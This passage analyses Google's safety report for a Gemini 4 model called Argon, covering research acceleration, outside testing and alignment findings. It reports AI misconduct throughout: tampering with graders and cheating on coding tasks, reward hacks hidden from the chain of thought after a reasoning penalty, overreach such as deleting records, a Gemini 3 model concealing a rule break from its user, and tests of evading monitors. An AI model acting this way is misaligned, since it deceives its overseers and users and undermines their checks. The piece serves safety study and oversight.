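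The 88% is good evidence that Google's programmers can't yet leave AI to do their work unsupervised. It is weaker evidence of how much time AI saves them, because a change counts the same whether a person steered it with three short messages or spent two days repairing it. A corrected typo also counts as much as a new training method. AI's independent contribution to research is therefore much smaller than 12% if the 12% are mostly routine repairs, but it could be larger if they include important experiments.

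For the automation level, an average over all code changes can also be misleading. The threshold refers to "any team", which most naturally means the model could replace whichever team Google chose. The 88% suggests that Argon is far from that. But "any" could also mean at least one. If Google had 100 teams with equal numbers of code changes and AI took over one completely, the lab-wide figure would fall by about one percentage point at most, so under that reading Google should report the figure for the most automated team.

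### How soon acceleration would show

The index can't yet show how much Argon speeds up research, because people developed the models on it up to October 2026 mostly using earlier AI. Argon's contribution will appear in its successors. For the same reason, a new model is very unlikely to reach the acceleration level by its release date unless Google has used it internally for a long time.

The large rise in AI's share of the coding is also recent. Code written in September has to be used in experiments, and the successful ideas then have to go into a training run, which takes time to finish and test. More than seven months passed between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon. If that gap is a rough guide, the effects of September's coding would show up in spring 2027. Improvements to the later stages of training could show up sooner.

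Even without a lag, a few months of data may not be enough. Suppose the index normally rises by ten points a year, and individual models typically land up to three points above or below the trend. If AI sped up progress by 50% from April onwards, the index would be only about two points higher than expected by September, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. After a full year, the difference would be five points, and several models in a row would probably be above the old trend.

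Changes in other inputs can also hide acceleration. Suppose computing power normally adds six points a year and better research adds four. If each adds five one year, the total is still ten, even though research has become 25% more productive. This is unlikely to have happened at Google in 2026, given how much Alphabet was spending. The more likely mistake is to credit extra computing power with gains that came partly from AI's help.

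If the steady index covers several years, in which AI went from writing almost none of Google's code to writing most of it, it still suggests that faster programming alone doesn't make models improve much faster. But the rise from 44% to 91% took only five months, so the index provides little evidence about the effect of Google's current level of automation.

The opposite finding would have required several models in a row above the trend while computing power grew at its usual rate. Argon could be the first of such a series or an exception. Google could get an answer sooner by randomly assigning research projects to teams with and without Argon, giving them equal computing power, and comparing how long they took to reach the same improvement. This would measure Argon's contribution directly, though slowing down half the projects would hurt a company in a close race.

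### Kavukcuoglu's later statement

The Financial Times published its interview with Kavukcuoglu on 29 November. The News International reports that he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Faisal adds that the interview contains no direct quote of him using the term, which was the newspaper's summary, and gives no figure for how much the technique helped.

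He had been more specific on Google DeepMind's podcast ten days earlier. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), he said AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models and run experiments with it. He also said the lab was still far from a complete loop in which AI develops successive generations of models without people. This agrees with the report's second finding.

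The interview and the report's first finding can also both be true, because they make different comparisons. Google's threshold compares progress with historical rates, while calling AI a major factor compares it with what would have happened without AI. Research often gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Suppose that, for that reason, the index would have risen by only seven points a year without AI, but rises by its usual ten with it. AI would then account for 30% of the progress, even though progress hadn't accelerated.

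The two accounts of Argon are harder to reconcile. In October, Google attributed the model's above-trend score to computing power and organisational investment. According to the November accounts, recursive self-improvement was behind a leap in capability that includes Argon. Both explanations may be partly right, but if so, the October explanation, as Decrypt reported it, left out recursive self-improvement, the cause that matters most for the acceleration level.

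财联社's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu also credited recursive self-improvement with the faster pace of releases. That pace is weak evidence that AI research is speeding up. The four Gemini 4 models are versions tuned for speed or for deeper research, and a lab can release more versions without its best model improving any faster. Google may also have developed them in parallel for months before releasing the first.

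Google had a motive for each statement. A finding of acceleration would have led to a safety case and a recommendation of much tighter security. By late November, the company had to convince investors that its spending was worthwhile, because worries about the spending had cut Alphabet's market value by nearly $500 billion in a single day the month before. The October finding deserves more weight for the period up to September because Google supported it with measurements. Google should repeat the assessment for Carbon and later models, especially if its chief believes that AI's help is now a major cause of its progress.

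The share of computing power that AI agents control would be a useful addition, because it could rise months before any effect on the index. Radar Digital notes that Google has not disclosed this share.

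## Cheating during training and reasoning that can be read

Argon doesn't always do its work honestly, and Google's figures on how much of its code AI writes don't measure this. Google found rare attempts by the model to tamper with the grading of its own work during training. On coding benchmarks, it tried a shortcut or some other form of cheating 2% of the time. It never sabotaged safety monitoring in tests that gave it the chance. Google also examined a small training run, separate from any released model, that mistakenly penalized the model's written reasoning. Over that run, the model wrote less about cheating but showed more signs of actually cheating.

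### How a score can reward a shortcut

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For programming tasks, the grader is often a set of automated tests. The developer wants software that works, but only the score affects training. A program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers passes the tests without solving the problem.

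Even a rare shortcut can spread quickly. Suppose one in 100 attempts at a hard task uses a shortcut, and these attempts pass 90% of the time, compared with 30% for honest attempts. If the developer keeps training the model to imitate its own passing attempts, the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts triples each round. After five rounds, about 71% of attempts use the shortcut. Rare tampering during training deserves attention even if it has no effect at the time, because further training will reinforce it if the grader misses it.

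Researchers usually call cheating during training "reward hacking". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes it from specification gaming, when a released model takes shortcuts on a user's task, though reward hacking may often lead to specification gaming. Better graders help, but they are unlikely to solve the problem completely. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward hacking in long programming tasks, cites a 2022 proof that almost no proxy for a real goal is "unhackable".

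### What the 2% covers

The Argon report begins its alignment assessment on page 90 and has a separate section on "specification gaming, cheating and overreach." The 2% rate includes failed attempts to cheat. At that rate, an agent that completes 1,000 programming tasks would try to cheat on about 20 of them. If the attempts cluster on the hardest tasks, where an honest solution is least likely to pass, a company that uses Argon mainly for difficult work would see a higher rate.

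The 2% figure also depends on how Google detected cheating. One method is to run the finished program on extra tests that the model never saw, which catches programs that only memorised the visible answers. Another is to have a language model read and judge the work. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared the two methods on programming problems where the model could manipulate the tests, and according to SpecBench, the language-model judges were better at detecting reward hacking. It is unclear which method Google used, but if it relied only on extra tests, the true rate could be higher than 2%.

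Cheating is easiest to detect in coding, where it is simple to check whether a model has altered a test file. A shortcut in a market analysis, such as inventing a figure instead of looking it up, is much harder to find. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tests models in eight settings, five of which don't involve coding. It is unclear whether Google measured Argon's cheating on any non-coding tasks.

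Other developers may already be doing better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely than before to cheat on complex tasks. If so, developers can reduce this behaviour considerably, and 2% isn't the lowest rate they can reach.

### Overreach

Overreach means doing more than the user authorised. For example, an agent asked to find out why a website is slow might also delete old database records to make it faster. An agent that overreaches may do the work very well, unlike one that games a specification and leaves the real work undone. Automated tests are therefore bad at detecting overreach, since the website really is faster. Testers have to record everything the agent did and compare it with what the user allowed, which is difficult when the user didn't state the limits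 exactly.

Argon's measured rate of overreach is unclear, but it may matter more to users than the 2%. Cheating on a coding task usually produces a bad program that someone can discard, while overreach can delete a database that may be impossible to recover.

### A staged chance to misbehave

A honeypot test gives a model a realistic opportunity to do something harmful that its task doesn't require. For example, an agent tidying up code might find the settings of the program that monitors it. Weakening those settings wouldn't help it finish the task, so a single clear attempt at sabotage would be strong evidence that something was wrong.

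Google found no attempt by Argon to sabotage safety monitoring in such tests. How reassuring this is depends on how many tests Google ran, which is also unclear. If a model makes no attempt in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its rate of sabotage is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 tests, the true rate could still be about 3%, and after 3,000 tests about 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that Argon didn't recognise the honeypots, which is doubtful because it did so well on the situational awareness challenges.

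### The penalty on written reasoning

Developers can often catch cheating by reading the chain of thought, because models tend to write down what they are about to do. Google has a rule against lowering a model's score for writing about cheating there, and the small training run shows what can happen without that rule.

Cheng quotes three results from Google's analysis. Over the course of training, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and words related to hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

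The 61% is easy to misread as a fall in cheating, or in cheating that the model openly discussed. It counts words. To estimate what happened to the cheating itself, suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and that the number grew in line with the signs in the solutions:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Silent hacks | 11.2 | 45.9 |
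| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

On these assumptions, the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while the number of open ones fell by only about 10%. The number of words about hacking fell much more, perhaps because the model wrote less about each hack or stopped discussing shortcuts that it considered and rejected.

The 26% is an indirect measure, so the total of 126 may be wrong, but the conclusion about silent hacks doesn't depend much on it. If the total had stayed at 100, silent hacks would still have more than tripled. Total hacking would have had to fall by 69% for silent hacks not to have increased, and the signs in the solutions suggest that it rose.

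A developer who judged this training run by the model's written reasoning would have seen a 61% improvement. If a monitor caught all the hacks the model mentioned in its reasoning, but no others, the share of cheating it caught would have fallen from 89% to 64%.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which it had hidden the model's thoughts, and there the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty also caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, because ordinary reinforcement learning can produce such a rise by itself. The comparison also seems to involve only one run of each kind, so the percentages could be quite different in a larger model or on other tasks.

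### Why the penalty backfires

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* divides the reward into two parts:

R = R(output) + R(reasoning)

The first part depends only on the final answer, for example whether the program passes its tests. The second depends only on the written reasoning, for example a penalty when a monitor detects something suspicious.

In the earlier example, honest attempts pass 30% of the time and shortcuts 90%. If a pass earns one point, an honest attempt earns 0.3 points on average and a shortcut 0.9. Suppose training also deducts 0.7 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. A shortcut that the model mentions then earns only 0.2 points on average, less than an honest attempt, so training discourages it. But a shortcut that the model doesn't mention still earns 0.9, so training will favour unmentioned shortcuts as soon as the model happens to try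 one.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that without such a penalty, training puts much less pressure on the model to hide anything, and favours whatever reasoning helps it reach a high-scoring answer. A model that needs to plan a complicated shortcut in writing would do worse if it stopped writing the plan down. This may be why most hacks in Google's run remained visible in the reasoning, and it suggests that models would stop writing out simple shortcuts first. If so, reading the reasoning would remain more useful for catching elaborate sabotage than small-scale cheating.

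Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had already described the effect in March 2025, when they found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to hide its intent while it continued to cheat. Google's report adds a second case, from its own training, and gives rates for how often the model cheated and how often its reasoning left that out.

### A rule that developers keep breaking

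Under this rule, Google gives up a direct way of correcting bad reasoning, but it can put more trust in the reasoning it reads. That is probably worthwhile for a model that can get past basic oversight, because the chain of thought is one of the few places where its plans might show.

The rule is hard to follow because a large training process has many graders, and any of them can receive the reasoning by mistake. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reviewed one such case in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had discovered that graders could see the chains of thought of several of its released models during training. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Anthropic made the same kind of mistake in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was at least the company's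 second independent incident, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

OpenAI found no clear damage to the readability of its models' reasoning, whereas Google found a lot. These results are compatible, because the reasoning had little measurable effect on the scores from OpenAI's graders, while Google attributes the change in its own run to direct pressure on the thoughts. Redwood Research mostly accepted OpenAI's conclusion but pointed out that the tests could have missed a small, specific effect. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and lost points only in those. That would be about 15 attempts per million, yet over a very large training run the model might learn to stop mentioning it. The reviewer thought it unlikely (perhaps 3%) that the training had suppressed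 concerning statements of this kind.

Google analysed its small run, which it says was not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of training on the chain of thought. It is unclear whether any grader had access to the reasoning during Argon's own training. If one did, Google's result would be a reason for concern, but the size of the effect would depend on how often this happened and how much the reasoning affected the scores.

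A developer that follows the rule perfectly may still end up with a model whose reasoning is less readable. Redwood Research notes that rewards for the final output can change the reasoning, and that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit the earlier model's habits. Some models are also better than others at controlling what they write in their chain of thought. Cheng reports that Gemini models have more of this control than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more than any current model. A model with this control can more easily keep a plan out of its reasoning, though having the control isn't evidence that it is concealing anything.

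### Is Argon just trying too hard?

Google attributes Argon's misconduct to the agent trying too hard to finish its assigned task, not to a hidden aim. On this reading, the model cheats or exceeds its authority because training has made it put too much weight on completion, and better training can correct that.

Google has some evidence for this from earlier models. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Gram, a system in which an AI auditor creates simulated workplaces and watches whether a Gemini model sabotages anything. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of scenarios, and in up to 8% when the auditor was trying to provoke them. Google's researchers found no sign of a coherent hidden aim, and attributed much of the behaviour to overeagerness and role-playing. Some models misbehaved because they recognised that they were being tested and concluded that they should pass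 by showing they could deceive. Argon's rates may be different, but these findings make Google's explanation more plausible.

The explanation fits overreach well, but it fits tampering with the grading much less well. An employee who is desperate to finish a report may work all night or borrow a colleague's password, but marking the report as finished doesn't finish it. A model that tampers with its grading is pursuing the score rather than the job. This second reading doesn't require a hidden plan either, but it is less benign, because such a model will do good work only where somebody checks properly.

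A post on an earlier model, *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, describes behaviour that overeagerness also doesn't fully explain. After an unexpected response from a tool, Gemini 3 recognised in its reasoning that a rule applied and that it could safely refuse. It broke the rule anyway, concealed this from the user, and reasoned about what an evaluator could see. Eagerness might explain why it broke the rule, but the concealment looks more like something a model would learn if training rewarded it for appearing to succeed.

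A third reading is that the model has its own aims and weakens oversight to pursue them. The honeypot result is mainly evidence against this reading. It does little to distinguish the first two, because neither an overeager model nor one that pursues its score would gain anything by sabotaging a monitor unrelated to its task. Google could distinguish them by telling Argon explicitly that shortcuts are unacceptable and that it is fine to report failure honestly. A model that was only trying to help should then mostly stop cheating. If Argon kept cheating and hid it, it would be very hard to argue that the model was just overeager.

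The difference matters for later models because small-scale cheating may escalate. SpecBench cites 2024 research in which gaming progressed from simple to severe forms. Developers also don't fully understand which parts of training make bad behavior more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure these influences separately. Such a method might show whether Argon's tampering came from rewards for finishing tasks or from particular graders that were easy to fool.

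Google's interpretation also depends on the chain of thought. The clearest evidence of why a model took a shortcut is what it wrote just before taking it. If it wrote nothing about the shortcut, an eager agent would look the same as a deceptive one.

### What a passed test is worth

Gogia, the analyst who called the cyberattack result a score on Google's own exam, warned that a model tampering with its grader puts every company's checks in doubt. Companies that use AI agents also rely on automated tests to decide whether the agents' work is good enough, and they usually look at far fewer results than Google's researchers do.

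The problem is worse when the work is harder. Suppose an agent cheats on 2% of its tasks and every cheat passes the company's tests. If its honest work passes 60% of the time, about 3% of passes are cheats. If the tasks are harder and honest work passes only 10% of the time, about 17% of passes are cheats. A company would therefore be most likely to accept fake work on the hardest tasks, where success seems most impressive.

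Gogia's warning is too strong if it means that automated checks are now worthless. In the first case, 97% of the passes are legitimate. A company can also keep its tests where the agent can't read or change them, and have a person check a random sample of the results. The warning applies most to companies that let an agent write both a program and its tests, since weak tests then make it easier for the agent to pass.

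## Outside testing and what commentators made of the report

Google designed most of the tests that Argon went through before release, and it had a commercial interest in releasing the model. It also reports independent external testing for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation. Roughly five of the report's more than ninety pages cover outside work, with about a page on each of these areas and two on external testing in general and work with "other third parties".

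Google included no sections on outside testing in its assessments of whether Argon speeds up AI research, whether it could evade oversight, and how large the overall risk of losing control is. Outsiders may still have contributed to these assessments, but they seem to have mainly tested what people could do with Argon, leaving Google to judge by itself what Argon might do on its own.

### Who tested the model

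It is unclear who the outside testers were, how long they had, which version of Argon they used, or whether they were free to publish. The version matters because testers who get little help from a model with its safeguards on can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards worked. Such a result provides almost no evidence about whether the model has reached a critical capability level.

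The right to publish matters at least as much. If a developer hires five groups and each has a 20% chance of finding something serious, the chance that at least one does is about 67%. The public will probably hear about such a finding if all five groups may publish, but if the developer condenses their work into a page, the public depends on the developer to include it.

Little is known about any voluntary review of Argon by the US government, including whether Google asked for one and what the reviewers found. A voluntary review gives the government no power to stop a release, but officials can learn about a danger early from it. That would be useful for Argon, because Google's promise to inform the authorities may not cover a model it is unsure about. Governments can publish the results of such reviews, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with its cyber results for Anthropic's Mythos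 Preview.

### Mowshowitz on Argon

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reviewed Argon's model card and safety report in a post that criticized them in detail. In a later newsletter, on 29 October 2026, he called Argon a good model "But Not Fully Frontier". He also wrote that the announcement of Gemini 4 Carbon "largely invalidates" his review, although the review could still be a starting point for looking at Carbon.

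He is right about the tests of ability, since a large leap in capability makes the old scores a poor guide to the new model. Some of the safeguard results also stop applying. A new model may represent the same idea with different numbers, so Google has to refit and retest its activation probes. Criticisms of Google's method remain relevant for longer, because a vague threshold or a test with too few participants has the same fault when Google applies it to Carbon.

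Argon being "not fully frontier" is not a strong reason to worry less about its safety until someone compares its safeguards with those of rival models. Google's framework lets the company count what rival models offer in favour of a release, but that argument depends on how well the models are protected as well as how capable they are. An attacker would get more from a slightly weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses, and FAR.AI found Argon's predecessor much easier to break than its best-protected rivals.

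In the same newsletter, Mowshowitz said he thought the recent wave of AI-assisted hacking had done no major damage yet because friendly security researchers were behind most of the important hacks, and that the world was "playing on borrowed time". If so, a quiet few weeks after Argon's release would be weak evidence that its cyber safeguards work, because people who want to cause damage may not have made full use of such models yet.

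### Other readers

Other commentators mostly discussed individual findings. Cheng examined the training run in which a penalty on written reasoning was followed by more cheating that the model didn't mention. Gogia objected to the cyberattack score and warned about tampering with graders. The GovAI post is about Google's framework, whose thresholds it criticises as vague, so its objections apply to the Argon report only where Google relies on those thresholds. It is unclear whether Google has replied to any of this commentary.

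Judging the whole report would take much more work. The outside review of Google's 2025 safety case on scheming took nearly 80 working days to cover one argument, and the Argon report contains several. Carbon followed so soon that few people had much reason to start such a review.

### Whether the report came too late

Dragan and Popa published their safety post just under 13 days after Kavukcuoglu announced Argon. The safety documents were published in time for ordinary customers but late for the vetted defenders.

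Those defenders had little need for the chapters on misuse, since Google had chosen them because it trusted them. The findings on Argon's own behavior mattered more to them, especially that it sometimes cheated on coding tasks. Such cheating could produce a patch that passes the tests without fixing the vulnerability, which is worse than no patch because the team then stops looking. It is unclear whether Google warned the defenders privately.

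Journalists also lacked the safety report at first. When Kovacs covered the launch on 1 October, Google had announced Argon's discovery of the flaw in hospital software but had not published the report. The first news coverage of a model that defenders could use without guardrails therefore appeared before outsiders could read Google's full account of the model's risks.

Outsiders also had no time to examine the full evidence and object before the general release. Google could change this fairly easily, because it already announces models well before most people can use them. Mowshowitz complained that this habit was bad marketing when Google did it with Carbon, but the gap could be useful for safety. If Google had published its report with the first announcement, researchers would have had almost two weeks to read it while only a select group was using the model.

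Google could answer that the report wasn't ready. The company was still adjusting the cyber guardrails at the end of September, so any results on their strength would have been provisional. That is a good reason to delay the chapter on safeguards, but a weaker reason to delay the results of the dangerous-ability tests, which don't depend on the final guardrails. Google could publish those results first and add the rest on the day of general release.

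### How it improves on earlier reports

Ordinary customers had a full account of Argon's tests as soon as they could use the model. Google had promised much less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes model cards as a source of "essential information" and says that a detailed technical report would follow once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. People could therefore use a preview of what was then Google's most advanced model without a full account of its tests.

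The scope has also grown. For Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google DeepMind covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and manipulation, and took only an "exploratory approach" to misalignment. The Argon report has a major part on loss of control, which is assessed against the thresholds, followed by an assessment of the model's conduct. It also has chapters on how well the misuse safeguards work and on who gets wider access.

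Google also disclosed unflattering information, such as the training run with the penalty on written reasoning. Customers would never have discovered that run by using Argon, and other developers can now learn from the mistake. Such admissions make the rest of the report somewhat more believable, although they don't show that Google included everything unfavourable.

The older rule of one detailed report per family would suit Gemini 4 poorly. If Mowshowitz is right about the size of the leap, a reader who relied on Argon's report would underestimate Carbon. Carbon's gain on ExploitGym is also a strong reason for a new full assessment under Google's framework.

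### What outsiders could check

More detail in the report would help readers judge the tests, but for many of Google's claims the obstacle is access.

| Google's claim | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Argon's scores on public cyber benchmarks | Anyone whose requests get past the cyber guardrails, such as a vetted defender |
| 14 of 15 stealth and situational awareness challenges passed | Researchers with ordinary access, for the challenges that Google kept from its public 2025 suite |
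| All 12 attack scenarios solved | A group with Google's scenarios and the version without cyber guardrails |
| Fewer than 1% of biological sub-tasks unlocked | Specialists whom Google allows to attack its safeguards |
| No significant acceleration of AI research | Someone who can see Google's internal index and its use of computing power |
| Tampering with grading was rare in training | Someone with Argon's training records |

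Outsiders can test the first two claims once the model is available. To test the attack scenarios and the biological safeguards, they need Google's cooperation, which Google could provide without revealing much about its business. The last two claims concern what happened inside the company, so testing the finished model would not settle them. An outsider would have to see unpublished records and judge whether Google's argument follows from them. Outside testing also seems to have been most limited in the part of the report that contains these two claims.

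### Outsiders at OpenAI

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI now allows at least some form of embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company. An embedded evaluator can ask for a record that the company didn't think to offer, whereas a reviewer who gets a prepared set of documents may not know that the record exists. But people who work alongside a company's staff for months, and need its permission to stay, may become reluctant to criticise it.

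METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has also tried to get past the monitoring that OpenAI uses on its internal agents. Mowshowitz summed up the result as "More work left to do." A similar exercise at Google would address the biggest gap in the outside testing of Argon. An outside group could draw largely on Google's stealth challenges to test the monitors that Google uses on its own agents, and publish how often Argon got past them.
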